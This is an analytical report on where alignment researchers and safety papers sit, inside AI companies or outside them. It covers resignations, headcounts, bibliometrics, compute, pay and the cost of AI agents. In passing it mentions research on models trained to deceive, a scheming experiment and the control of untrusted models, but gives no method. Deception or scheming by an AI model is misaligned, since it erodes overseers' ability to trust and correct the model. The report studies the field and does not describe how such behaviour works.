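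The effect of leaving depends heavily on the replacement. Suppose a researcher does 10 units of useful alignment work a year at a company and could do 5 at a non-profit. If the replacement would do 8, leaving raises the total from 10 to 13. If the replacement would do only 3, leaving lowers it to 8. So the claim that companies can easily replace people is, taken alone, an argument for leaving, at least for anyone with useful work to go to. Halberstadt's argument requires a replacement who is equally skilled but much less well motivated. That could be true of some posts, but people with no interest in the dangers of AI seem unlikely to join a company's alignment team.

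Halberstadt also advised people to make their limits public before they start a job, and thought a resignation, especially a joint one, would carry more weight than a refusal to apply. Coxon's case supports this, since few people would have read a post by a 27-year-old who had decided not to apply to Anthropic.

In *Against SURA*, the writer Scott Alexander made a broader strategic case against "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA), his name for the view that employees should quit and companies should stop even if their rivals do not. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander argues that a global pause, or Plan A, would be best but probably will not happen. He therefore thinks much of humanity's chance of a good outcome lies in Plan C, in which the more careful companies stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safe. Plan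 C needs people inside those companies who understand alignment, and they are the people most likely to resign if urged to.

Mowshowitz agreed that Plan A may fail and that somebody has to prepare for that. But he doubted that a few more resignations would hurt Plan C, and thought people who quit while raising the alarm clearly help bring about a pause. There is little evidence for this so far. Coxon got lawmakers' attention, but no law limiting AI development had followed by December. Later resignations will also probably attract less notice than the first.

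Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to Plan C itself in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argued that anyone can decide they are the good side and should therefore build the dangerous technology first, and that if everyone reasons this way, the result is the race they all wanted to avoid. He said he had only medium confidence in this argument, but it is hard for Anthropic's defenders to answer, because OpenAI's founders had also presented themselves as the responsible developers, and Anthropic's founders soon stopped believing them.

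Irving thought Alexander had argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), he described a company that stops its capabilities research, moves those staff to alignment and products, and starts training again if its rivals don't follow. He granted that the company would find it hard to judge whether its rivals were responding, because the evidence would be ambiguous. Under Irving's plan, nobody would need to resign, and the companies' share of alignment research would go up.

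### A reversal, or a few well-known cases?

The departures look less like a reversal when one asks what each did to the companies' share of alignment research.

| Researcher | Move | Effect on the companies' share |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | DeepMind to the British government, by early 2024 | Lower |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI to Anthropic, 2024 | None |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic to METR, 2026 | Lower |
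| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic to outside the industry, 2026 | None, as he worked on pretraining |
| David Robinson | OpenAI to no announced employer, 2026 | Little or none, as he mainly wrote safety reports |

Coxon and Robinson got by far the most attention, but neither was an alignment researcher. Benton, who was much less famous, is the clearest case of a researcher moving from a company to an independent organisation. Even his move lowers the companies' share only until Anthropic fills his post, and his new employer mostly evaluates companies' systems, which is AI safety research in the wider sense.

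AI companies do not publish how many alignment researchers they hire and lose each year, so the known departures are poor evidence about the net flow. If a team of 30, the size of OpenAI's in 2022, lost three people and hired six, it would grow by a tenth, but newspapers would report only the three departures. The known cases do show that researchers who want to leave the companies can now find paid positions in alignment research elsewhere, sometimes with access to the companies' models. This was hardly true in 2020, when Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring.

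Bengio's letter might have its largest effect on people who never join an AI company. Some people must have been turning these jobs down for Halberstadt to write against a boycott, but nobody has counted them.

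## How much moved: counts of researchers and papers

Counting everyone in the field gives a better measure of the companies' share of alignment research than a few well-known departures. If $C$ is the number of researchers at AI companies and $O$ the number everywhere else, the companies' share is

$$s = \frac{C}{C+O}$$

The total number of researchers is $N = C+O$. One transfer from an institute to a company raises the companies' share $s$ by $1/N$, one new hire at a company raises it by $(1-s)/(N+1)$, and the loss of one outside post raises it by $s/(N-1)$. In a field of 100 people with 20 at companies, these increases are 1 percentage point for the transfer, 0.8 for the hire and 0.2 for the lost post. Closures of institutes therefore barely change the share while companies employ few of the researchers, and change it much more once companies employ most of them.

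The share alone does not reveal what caused it. In this invented example, three different histories take the companies from 20% to 50%:

| | Companies | Outside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 30 people transfer | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Companies hire 60 newcomers | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Outside groups lose 60 posts | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Transfers to AI companies and closures of independent institutes both reduce the number of researchers outside AI companies. If that number has grown, newcomers must have entered the field, either by joining companies directly or by replacing people who left for one. Distinguishing between these two paths requires career records as well as headcounts.

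### Headcounts in 2022 and 2025

The most complete headcounts come from someone who counted the people in technical AI safety research, organisation by organisation, in 2022 and again in September 2025. Both counts are in full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one.

The 2022 count came to 277 researchers, which the compiler rounded to about 300, with a plausible range of 99 to 558. The compiler used an organisation's staff page if it had one, and otherwise asked people who worked there, counted the names on recent papers and posts, or looked at LinkedIn. DeepMind and OpenAI had 20 researchers each and Anthropic had 15, though the compiler had little confidence in the Anthropic figure. Together the three companies had 55 of the 277, or 20%.

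The companies' share depends a good deal on the table's largest row, "Other", which covers 80 people who had recently posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and worked at none of the listed organisations. Many were independent researchers, students or trainees. Without this row, the companies' share rises to 28%. Thomas and Eli's broader estimates for the same year put 85 to 90 people at the three companies, and using those instead would raise the share to between 37% and 39%.

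Counting more university researchers lowers the companies' share. Another estimate, from December 2022, combined three methods, which gave averages of 196, 267 and 580 technical researchers. The highest figure included some academic computer scientists. If 55 of these people worked at companies, the companies' share was 28%, 21% or 9%.

By September 2025 the compiler had found 620 full-time equivalents in active organisations. Anthropic had 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5.

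| | Companies | Outside | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2014 | about 0 | about 5 | about 0% |
| 2022 | 55 | 222 | 20% |
| September 2025 | 90 | 530 | 15% |

The fall from 20% to 15% may be an artifact of how the lists were compiled. The compiler searched more widely the second time and added groups that already existed in 2022, such as Stanford's Center for AI Safety, founded in 2018 and listed with 20 people. The later list also includes several firms that sell security for AI systems, and it lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

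Still, much of the growth outside the companies must be real, because organisations founded in 2023 or later account for about 240 of the 530 outside researchers. The largest of these organisations are Britain's AI Security Institute (50 researchers), METR (31) and Goodfire (29), a start-up that studies the inner workings of models.

Outside researchers are probably undercounted too. An academic objected that the 2025 list counts people at organisations known for AI safety, so it would miss a university researcher who does the same work without using the label. The list's compiler agreed with this main point. The academic also suggested looking for more researchers at Chinese institutes.

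### Checking the company figures

One reader was surprised by how low the 2025 figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were. The compiler explained that they came partly from the companies' research agendas and publications, and covered only teams working full time on safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The compiler acknowledged that this could miss many staff who worked on safety some of the time.

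DeepMind's figure is the easiest to check. In 2024 a member of its safety team wrote that the number of people on the teams working on alignment and severe risks could defensibly be put at anywhere from 30 to 50, depending on where one drew the boundary. This excluded people who worked on the safety of present-day products. The teams had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Those growth rates imply that they had between 16 and 26 people at the end of 2022, which fits the earlier count of 20 well. Another year of growth at 37% would have brought them to between 41 and 69 people by the late summer of 2025, so the later figure of 30 looks too low.

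OpenAI and Anthropic don't seem to have published comparable numbers. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that, according to a former OpenAI researcher who spoke to Fortune, nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left by August 2024. If there had been 30 of them, as Thomas and Eli estimated for 2022, slightly more than 15 would have remained. That is close to the compiler's figure, but it doesn't include anyone OpenAI hired over the following year.

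Olson (2026) gave a much higher estimate in a March 2026 column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI had around 200 of the safety staff and xAI had two or three, which leaves roughly 170 for Anthropic and DeepMind together.

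Olson's figure is hard to compare with the others because it is not clear what counted as a safety job. The term could include alignment research, testing models for weaknesses, policy work, and keeping abusive users off a chatbot, so OpenAI could have 200 people in such jobs but only a few dozen alignment researchers.

Each correction changes the companies' share:

| Figures for the companies | Companies | Outside | Companies' share |
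|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 list, unchanged | 90 | 530 | 15% |
| DeepMind raised to 50 | 110 | 530 | 17% |
| DeepMind raised to 70 | 130 | 530 | 20% |
| Olson's count of all safety staff | 373 | 530 | 41% |

The last row compares a broad count of company staff in 2026 with a narrower count of everyone else in 2025, so 41% is probably too high for alignment research. A share of 15% to 25% seems more likely, though nobody has good enough data to rule out 30%. The companies don't have a majority in any row. Excluding the outside organisations that the compiler filed under model testing, security or forecasting would reduce the outside total from 530 to 404, which is still more than Olson's 373.

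The companies' share is well below the 65% of new AI PhDs who went into industry in 2024, though that figure counts one year's hires and covers far more employers.

### Transfers, new hires and closures

By these headcounts, closures contributed little to the companies' rise. The 2025 list marks three research groups as ended in 2024: FHI and MIRI's technical team, with 10 people each, and a group of 5 at New York University. If all 25 people were still in those posts, the companies would have 90 of 645 researchers, or 14.0% instead of 14.5%. The closures did affect which kinds of research survived.

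The same compiler's graphs of the field's growth can't show an institute shrinking. For the 2022 version, the compiler assumed that every organisation had grown in a straight line from zero in its founding year to its 2022 size. FHI therefore appears to grow steadily from 2005 to 2022, although it had about 40 staff before the pandemic and about 20 in 2022.

Transfers from the institutes to companies are harder to measure. In 2014 the institutes had about five salaried technical researchers. Even if all of them had joined companies, they would have made up less than a tenth of the companies' 55 researchers in 2022. But the institutes kept recruiting after 2014, and some of those recruits also moved to companies.

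The best public record of such careers is AI Watch, Issa Rice's website listing people and the positions they have held in AI safety. It lists ten people who have held positions both at MIRI or FHI and at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic: Nick Bostrom, Miles Brundage, Ryan Carey, Paul Christiano, Victoria Krakovna, Jan Leike, Jade Leung, Benjamin Mann, Girish Sastry and Jeremy Schlatter. Counting the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley as a third institute adds five more.

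Not all ten moved from alignment research at an institute to alignment research at a company. Bostrom was an outside fellow at DeepMind, and Brundage worked on policy. Christiano was an FHI research associate while working at OpenAI.

AI Watch also has large gaps. Rice last updated it in May 2023, and almost three quarters of its 7,982 positions have no end date, so it is often impossible to tell which job came first. It is missing Evan Hubinger's job at Anthropic, Sebastian Farquhar's and Allan Dafoe's jobs at DeepMind, and William Saunders's job at OpenAI. Adding these four brings the total to 14.

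Ten of the 44 people listed under FHI also worked with one of the three companies, compared with 8 of the 178 listed under MIRI. Four people are counted in both figures, so the total is 14. MIRI's list includes donors and advisers, such as Peter Thiel and Jed McCaleb, so the true difference is smaller than the gap between 23% and 4%. Still, FHI seems to have sent a sizeable minority of its people to companies, though it was too small for that to be many people.

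If all 14 had been doing alignment research at companies in 2022, they would have been a quarter of the 55. But Christiano had already left OpenAI, Hubinger had not yet joined Anthropic, and several others never did alignment research at a company. The true proportion was probably closer to a tenth, although a fuller record would turn up more names.

New hiring therefore best explains most of the companies' growth. The new researchers came from universities, other parts of the same companies and jobs outside the field. Transfers supplied few researchers, but some of them went on to lead teams, so a headcount understates their influence. The outside groups also recruited newcomers, and did so faster. Between the two counts, the companies gained 35 researchers and everyone else gained 308. Even if half of the outside increase came from more thorough searching, the outside groups still added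 more than four times as many people as the companies.

### Papers from 2016 to 2020

Paper counts go back further than the headcounts. Riedel and Deibel built a bibliography of research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They tried to find every paper, book or report that 17 organisations concerned with AI safety produced from 2016 to 2020, and collected about 360. The largest contributors of technical work were two independent institutes, CHAI and FHI, and two companies, DeepMind and OpenAI.

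Riedel and Deibel declined to draw trends for individual organisations, so they did not say whether the companies were gaining on the institutes. Their count of technical papers fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, with drops at all four of the largest contributors, and they could not explain why. The number of papers on policy and strategy did not fall, and more of those appeared at conferences than the year before, which counts against the pandemic as an explanation. Some recent papers were probably missing, because organisations often learn late what their researchers have published, but that should have affected policy papers as well.

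Other parts of their data suggest a shift in where the work appeared. Technical papers from all organisations fell only from 92 to 82, so those from outside the 17 organisations rose from 19 to 32. With blog posts included, the total rose from 125 to 161, though Riedel and Deibel collected the posts haphazardly and a post usually contains less research than a paper.

Paper counts can mislead when applied to a single organisation such as MIRI. It had stopped publishing most of its results, and its only 2020 publications other than blog posts were papers that had been available as drafts for several years. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, for example, had been public since at least 2017, so a count by publication date would assign that work to the wrong year.

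The bibliography may also overstate the companies' share. Riedel and Deibel included a paper only if concern about transformative AI had motivated it, which is difficult to judge from outside. One researcher complained that they had included much of DeepMind's work on adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them) but left out very similar university work. In one case they had listed a paper with DeepMind co-authors but omitted one without them, although it had the same first author, came out the same year and had four times as many citations. Riedel replied that he would drop most of the DeepMind papers too, which would have lowered the companies' share.

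### Company papers since 2022

Delaney and colleagues counted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, or about 31 a year. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author gave the company as an affiliation.

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
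| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned models | 1 |

They found no papers on the safety of interacting AI systems or on controlling models that might be misaligned. Of the 80 papers, 59 are on topics closer to alignment. The rest cover robustness, dangerous abilities and the removal of knowledge, which belong mainly to AI safety research in the wider sense. The companies' share can't be calculated without a matching count of outside papers.

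A 2026 study used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Based on titles and abstracts, the model classed 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety papers. Their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The 2026 figure excludes that year's NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

The researchers then searched the papers for links to a list of safety organisations and funders, and confirmed them for about 600. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. At most 232 of the papers they identified had an author from any of the three companies, because adding the counts includes a paper twice if it has authors from two of them.

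The companies account for at most 39% of the 600 linked papers, but only 10% of all 2,328. The 39% is not a reliable estimate of their share of all safety papers because the researchers chose which organisations to look for. Safety papers from a university group with no safety funder, for example, could be left out of the 600. The search also missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, so the companies' share of all safety papers could be closer to 11%.

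The companies led far fewer papers than they co-wrote. DeepMind led 42 of the 107 it co-wrote. Only MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, led more, with 48 and 46. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore led at most 42 each, so the three companies together led at most 126, about 5% of all the safety papers. The researchers acknowledged that they credited papers too generously to Mila and other non-corporate organisations, so some of the gap between those organisations and the companies comes from the method.

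Some of it also reflects how company researchers work. Shah and Farquhar (2026) reported in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their Google DeepMind safety team had advised more than 70 outside pieces of research in two years. If an adviser becomes a co-author, the paper counts toward DeepMind's total even if a student elsewhere did most of the work, but it might not count if the adviser appears only in the acknowledgements.

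The conference study's "safety" category is also broader than alignment. About 1,350 of the papers concern interpretability, alignment training, scalable oversight, deception, agent foundations, control of untrusted models or deliberately misaligned models. Even if all 232 company papers were among these, the companies' share would be 17%.

The share of safety papers linked to a listed organisation or funder has fallen. In 2019, five of the nine papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers that the researchers could retrieve did. Most of the growth came from people with no visible tie to the institutes, the companies or their usual donors. This fits the headcounts, which also show many newcomers to the field.

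Companies look even smaller under broader definitions. ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks research on new technologies, counted AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024. Carnegie Mellon University had the most, with 646, followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing with 588. The leading company had 363. US organisations contributed to 11,829 articles, or 21% of the world total, which implies a total of about 56,000 and a share of well under 1% for the leading company. ETO's definition is so broad that the German engineering firm Bosch ranks eighth among companies. But the leading company's articles averaged 200 citations each, compared with 90 for Carnegie Mellon's, so a simple count probably undervalues them.

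### What companies leave unpublished

All of these paper counts miss work that companies don't publish. Delaney and colleagues gave several reasons for not publishing. A description of a safeguard can help people get around it. A method that makes a model safer may also make it more useful, in which case publishing it helps competitors. Foreign governments could also use some results. Sometimes researchers don't want to spend weeks writing a paper.

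Much of DeepMind's alignment research is unpublished. Shah and Farquhar wrote that the people studying how to oversee stronger AI systems spend most of their time on experiments with debate, and that none of this recent work had been published. Most of the team's work on safeguards was also unpublished. The team had also begun working closely with the developers of Gemini, Google's main AI model, to build safety methods into it. Such work might change how a model behaves for hundreds of millions of people without producing a paper.

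*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) adds second-hand evidence that permission is part of the problem. Safety researchers at DeepMind had told its author that they had more trouble than people at other companies getting resources or approval to publish. The author also used a language model to classify, by title, 59 research posts and papers from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 from DeepMind. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. The author suspected that Anthropic's product teams had begun to publish more, in which case its safety research may not have shrunk.

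Unpublished work seems very unlikely to give the companies a majority of papers. To reach half of the papers in the conference study, they would need about 1,860 more, or eight unpublished papers for each one they had put their names to. A majority of the research effort is less far-fetched, since one experiment on a leading model can take more people and computing power than dozens of university papers.

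Secrecy affects the headcounts too, because the 2025 list's estimates of company team sizes are based partly on the teams' publications. If a company moved ten researchers from writing papers to building safeguards for its next model, both the headcount and the paper count could fall while the number of people working on safety stayed the same. The two low counts are therefore not independent evidence. People doing safety work at DeepMind have become especially hard to count, because work done mostly by one team in 2024 is now spread across many teams at Google, including security and product staff whose job titles may not mention safety.

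## Why alignment research moved, compared with machine learning

In 2019 industry employed 68% of AI researchers in the United States. In 2025 the three AI companies probably employed 15% to 25% of alignment researchers. Alignment research therefore moved into companies later than machine learning did, and much less of it moved. The causes also differed. For example, alignment researchers who worked with pen and paper had no reason to leave over a shortage of computing power.

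### A joint timeline

| Years | Machine learning | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2004 | Industry employs about half of AI researchers and hires about a fifth of new AI PhDs | Yudkowsky is MIRI's only researcher |
| 2010 | Half of new AI PhDs go into industry | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind |
| 2013–2014 | Google hires Hinton, and Facebook hires LeCun | About five people hold salaried technical posts, all at MIRI and FHI |
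| 2016 | Two thirds of new AI PhDs go into industry | DeepMind builds a safety team of three to four |
| 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer, and young academics start leaving faster for large firms | OpenAI and DeepMind publish the human feedback experiment |
| 2018–2021 | Industry's share of conference papers peaks | Oxford freezes FHI's hiring, MIRI gives up its main programme, and former OpenAI staff found Anthropic |
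| 2022 | 77% of new AI PhDs go into industry | Companies employ about 20% of alignment researchers |
| 2024–2025 | 65% of new AI PhDs go into industry (2024) | FHI closes, and companies employ 15% to 25% of alignment researchers |

The first well-known hires in alignment came three to four years after those in machine learning. Hinton joined Google in 2013, and DeepMind put its safety team together in late 2016. The lag is longer by the PhD figures, because new PhDs were already moving into industry before 2010, at least six years before DeepMind had a safety team. The share of researchers in industry can't be used to measure the lag, because industry employed 48% of AI researchers as early as 2001 and AI companies have probably never employed that share of alignment researchers.

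Three to four years is the most useful estimate of the delay because it comes from comparing similar events. The delay occurred partly because a company needs an AI laboratory before it can have a safety team, and OpenAI did not exist until the end of 2015.

Industry's share of published machine learning research has since fallen. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that, among experimental papers at five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024, the share with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021. One explanation it offers is that companies still submit only what is essentially academic work by people with academic backgrounds. If so, the drop reflects what companies choose to publish more than where researchers work. Similarly, in alignment, DeepMind's safety team had published none of its recent debate experiments by July 2026.

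### First jobs and headcounts

The widely quoted 70% for machine learning is the share of one year's new PhDs who took their first jobs in industry, while the alignment headcounts cover everyone working in the field on one date. These measures can differ widely. In the early 2000s, industry employed about half of AI researchers but hired only about a fifth of new AI PhDs. New hiring also takes years to change the makeup of a whole field. If a field has 1,000 researchers, half of them in industry, and 70 of 100 new PhDs go into industry, industry's share of the field rises only from 50% to 51.8%.

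The 68% from US employment records is the better figure to compare with the alignment headcounts, and is close to 70%. But those records count non-profits as industry. Counted that way, MIRI's three researchers would have put 60% of alignment research "in industry" in the spring of 2014, when no AI company employed anyone to do it.

A like-for-like comparison of where alignment and machine learning researchers work would need the same employer categories, date and countries for both fields. Comparing where they start would require a record of the first job of everyone who began alignment research in a given year, with or without a PhD. Nobody seems to have done either. The closest substitute for first-job records is the change between the two alignment headcounts. Companies gained 35 of the 343 posts added between 2022 and 2025, or 10%.

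That 10% is probably too low. If DeepMind had 70 people in 2025 instead of 30, and half of the growth elsewhere came from more thorough searching, the companies would account for 33% of the growth. That is still about half the share of new AI PhDs who went into industry in 2024.

### Computing power

The need for computing power does not explain well why alignment researchers began moving into companies, since it should have drawn those with the most expensive experiments first. Leike was a theorist when DeepMind hired him in 2016, and the following year's human feedback experiment was cheap enough for an institute to run. MIRI's agent foundations research needed almost no computing power, so its researchers had no reason to leave to get more.

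Computing power could matter only after researchers switched to experimenting on large language models, around 2019. It better explains the moves after that date. Christiano found that debate needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected, and no institute could have trained one. His own career is also consistent with this explanation, since he left OpenAI in 2021 to do theory, which didn't require a company's computers.

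The growth since 2022 is harder to explain this way, because most of the new jobs have been outside the companies. Independent groups can run many experiments on models that others have paid to train, as Redwood did from the start. Machine learning researchers, by contrast, often wanted to train the large models themselves.

### Anthropic's argument for leading models

An institute with enough money can rent computing power, but it cannot buy access to the inner workings of a leading model if its developer keeps them secret. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that companies' dominance in building AI models has already affected what safety researchers study.

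The fullest case for doing safety research inside a company is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published that March. Anthropic wrote that the need to study "frontier" systems, the most capable of their time, was a major reason it existed. It gave four arguments:

1. Many of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, and researchers may be unable to make progress on them without such systems.
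2. Some safety methods, including debate and constitutional AI, work only on large models.
3. Researchers have to see how dangers and safety methods change as models grow, because they care about future models.
4. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it.

Anthropic added in a footnote that access as an ordinary customer was not enough, because researchers who study a model's internal workings or retrain it need to develop such models in-house. Anthropic also wanted an organisation that could quickly build new safety research into products.

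Christiano's experience with debate supports the claim that some methods need large models. The claim about how dangers change with model size only partly supports using leading models, since measuring a trend also requires small and medium-sized ones. The argument about proving that a system is dangerous is the most uncomfortable, because collecting the proof would mean building that system.

Anthropic's own work suggests that some alignment research does not need the largest models. By March 2023 its interpretability researchers had made much of their progress on small language models, including finding a mechanism that seems to explain much of how a model learns from examples in its prompt. Anthropic also planned to study deception by deliberately training models too small to do harm to deceive, and said it did not plan to do this with models capable of serious harm. Delaney and colleagues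 thought universities might be particularly well suited to interpretability, because better techniques do not require the largest models and the work leads easily to papers. Nearly a quarter of the company safety papers they counted were on interpretability, for which leading models were useful but often not essential.

Another objection is that the argument gives a safety-minded company a reason to join the race. Anthropic acknowledged this problem and described some precautions. It generally did not publish research that made models more capable. It had a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research and delayed its release until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. These precautions limit what rivals can learn from Anthropic, but they leave it free to train more capable models.

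*The Checklist*, an essay on what Anthropic would have to do for AI safety to succeed, treats keeping up on capabilities as part of preparing for safety, because safety work depends heavily on access to the newest technology. On this view, a failed training run or a missed breakthrough would also be a setback for safety. If several companies reason this way, each one's progress gives the others a reason to go faster.

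The value of Anthropic's bet also depends on how hard alignment is, which Anthropic said it did not know. If alignment is easy, existing methods are largely sufficient and the bet matters less. If it is difficult but possible, experiments on leading models could determine whether it succeeds. If it is practically impossible, Anthropic saw its job as collecting evidence of this and raising the alarm. But Anthropic also warned that the impossible case might look like the easy one until very powerful systems exist. A company could therefore keep building for years when it most needed to stop.

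Even if safety research needs leading models, researchers don't have to work for the companies that own them. Apollo Research, an outside organization, ran its 2025 scheming experiment with OpenAI. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But a company that gives outsiders access also controls what they can publish, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

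This argument can draw people into companies whether or not it is correct. Anthropic's founders acted on it, and Hubinger gave a similar reason for leaving MIRI in 2023. It cannot explain the first safety teams, because in 2016 nobody had a language model worth joining a company to study.

### What safety researchers earn

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of safety researchers' pay inside and outside companies, and the available figures cover AI researchers in general. Epoch AI estimated that pay ranges from around $50,000 a year for postdocs to over $30 million for the most sought-after company researchers. Few alignment researchers are likely to be at the top of that range, and non-profits outside universities need not pay university salaries. MIRI spent about $370,000 per researcher in 2020, but that figure included all its other costs, so average pay must have been well below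 it.

The timing of the move is not evidence that pay in particular caused it. Company pay for top AI researchers started rising sharply around 2012, four years before DeepMind had a safety team. It was still far higher than pay elsewhere after 2022, when outside groups were adding alignment researchers faster than the companies were. Pay could still have decided many individual moves, particularly for people choosing between a company and a temporary university post.

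Several people have also given up money by leaving companies. Christiano and Benton went to non-profits, and Coxon reportedly lost shares by resigning. These cases are weaker evidence about the influence of pay than they seem, because the people who resign are likely to be those who care least about money, and someone who has worked at a leading company for years may already have enough.

In both fields, some researchers avoided the choice by holding two positions. The Becker Friedman Institute reports that from about 2017, academics in AI earned a growing share of their income from second jobs. Anasse Bari of New York University told Fortune (2025) that joint posts had since declined because companies offered millions of dollars for a full-time commitment. Other professors had noticed no change. Leike and Christiano both kept links with FHI while they worked for companies, but as research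 associates, so little can be inferred from these positions about what either man earned.

### Influence over the companies

Many alignment researchers joined companies because they expected those companies to build the systems they were worried about. Open Philanthropy used the same reasoning in 2017, when its grant to OpenAI came with a board seat. The machine learning researchers who had moved to companies earlier had no obvious equivalent of this motive, since most of them were not trying to restrain their new employers.

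The departures of 2026 help separate influence from the other causes. The companies' computers and salaries had not got worse, so researchers who came for those had no new reason to leave. Benton and Robinson left because they had concluded that pressure for safety had to come from outside the companies. Leike's resignation in 2024 is harder to classify, because he complained about both OpenAI's priorities and a shortage of computing power, then moved to another company.

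This evidence consists mainly of what people have said about themselves, which makes it less reliable. Wanting to make AI safer is a more flattering reason to join OpenAI than wanting a large salary, and many people probably had both reasons.

Founders' views explain where company safety teams appeared. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motive for founding all three companies they studied. Meta began hiring leading machine learning researchers in 2013, when it was called Facebook, but in the 2025 count it had far fewer safety researchers than Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

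A founder's concern about AI does not ensure that a company will do safety research, though. Elon Musk funded early safety research and helped found OpenAI, but Olson found almost no safety staff at Musk's later company, xAI. Founders' concern also explains the timing poorly, since Legg was already worried about AI in 2011, five years before DeepMind formed its safety team.

### Funders, universities and the institute that stayed

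MIRI had years of reserves when it shrank, and FHI had a grant it could not spend, so a loss of funding does not explain why the field moved. Open Philanthropy gave far more to OpenAI than to MIRI in 2017, which probably helped make safety work at companies respectable, but it went on to support both institutes generously.

University rules explain much of FHI's decline but very little else about why alignment research moved. MIRI also shrank, though it was not part of a university. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, had the equivalent of about 20 full-time people in 2022, six years after Stuart Russell founded it.

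CHAI is also a good test of the other causes, because it faced the same competition from companies as any other university group. Its research shows one way to survive without a company's resources, which is to work on mathematical arguments that a larger language model would not improve. *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, analyzes what happens when people care about many features of the world but give a machine a goal that mentions only some of them. Because all the features draw on the same limited resources, the machine keeps improving the ones in its goal by running down the rest.

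Other researchers at CHAI chose experiments they could afford. Daniel Filan and colleagues looked for groups of neurons in a neural network that connect strongly to each other and weakly to the rest, which could make the network easier to understand. They found more of this grouping in trained networks than in random ones. Another project, with co-authors from OpenAI, was a contest to use human feedback to train programs to do Minecraft tasks, such as building an attractive waterfall. The game has no score for beauty, so contestants had to find ways to learn what people wanted.

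CHAI lost people to companies, including Rohin Shah, but graduate students are expected to leave, and new ones arrive every year. A university group can therefore supply companies with researchers for a long time without shrinking, much as computer science departments did in machine learning. FHI had a similar supply of young researchers until the hiring freeze ended it, and MIRI never ran a doctoral programme.

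### The price of AI research labour in 2026

Access to AI now also depends on money, because researchers hand programming and experiments to AI agents that work for hours with little supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, at the list prices outside customers pay. That is $600,000 over a year of 250 working days.

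| | Per researcher per year |
|---|---|
| AI use by OpenAI's median researcher, at the October 2026 rate | $600,000 |
| The same at the mid-August 2026 rate | $150,000 |
| MIRI's whole budget in 2020, divided among about 20 researchers | $370,000 |
| A typical postdoc's pay, as Epoch AI estimates it | $50,000 |

At October's rate, a year of one researcher's AI use would cost 1.6 times what MIRI spent per researcher in 2020, or as much as twelve postdocs. OpenAI runs its own models, so its cost is presumably lower than the list price. Some researchers used far more, up to $23,000 a day according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). A year at that rate would cost $5.75 million, more than three quarters of MIRI's total spending in 2020.

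These figures will soon be out of date. The median was just above $600 a day in mid-August (Fortune, 2026) and roughly quadrupled over the next two months. That matches the rate Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Growth at that pace cannot continue for long, since seven more doublings would bring the median to about $77 million a year per researcher.

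The amount of AI researchers use is a poor guide to how much good research they produce. The Rundown AI reported that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, but that OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". However, when a survey of 101 people posed a hypothetical trade, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The figures also cover OpenAI's researchers in general, so its alignment researchers may use AI more or less than the median.

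Money can solve much of this for an independent institute. Giving all 530 outside researchers in the 2025 count the same amount of AI would cost about $318 million a year. OpenAI's $10 million grant programme of 2023 would cover fewer than 17 of them for a year. LawZero is in a better position, since its government funding could pay for 100 researchers' AI for about three years if it spent the money on nothing else.

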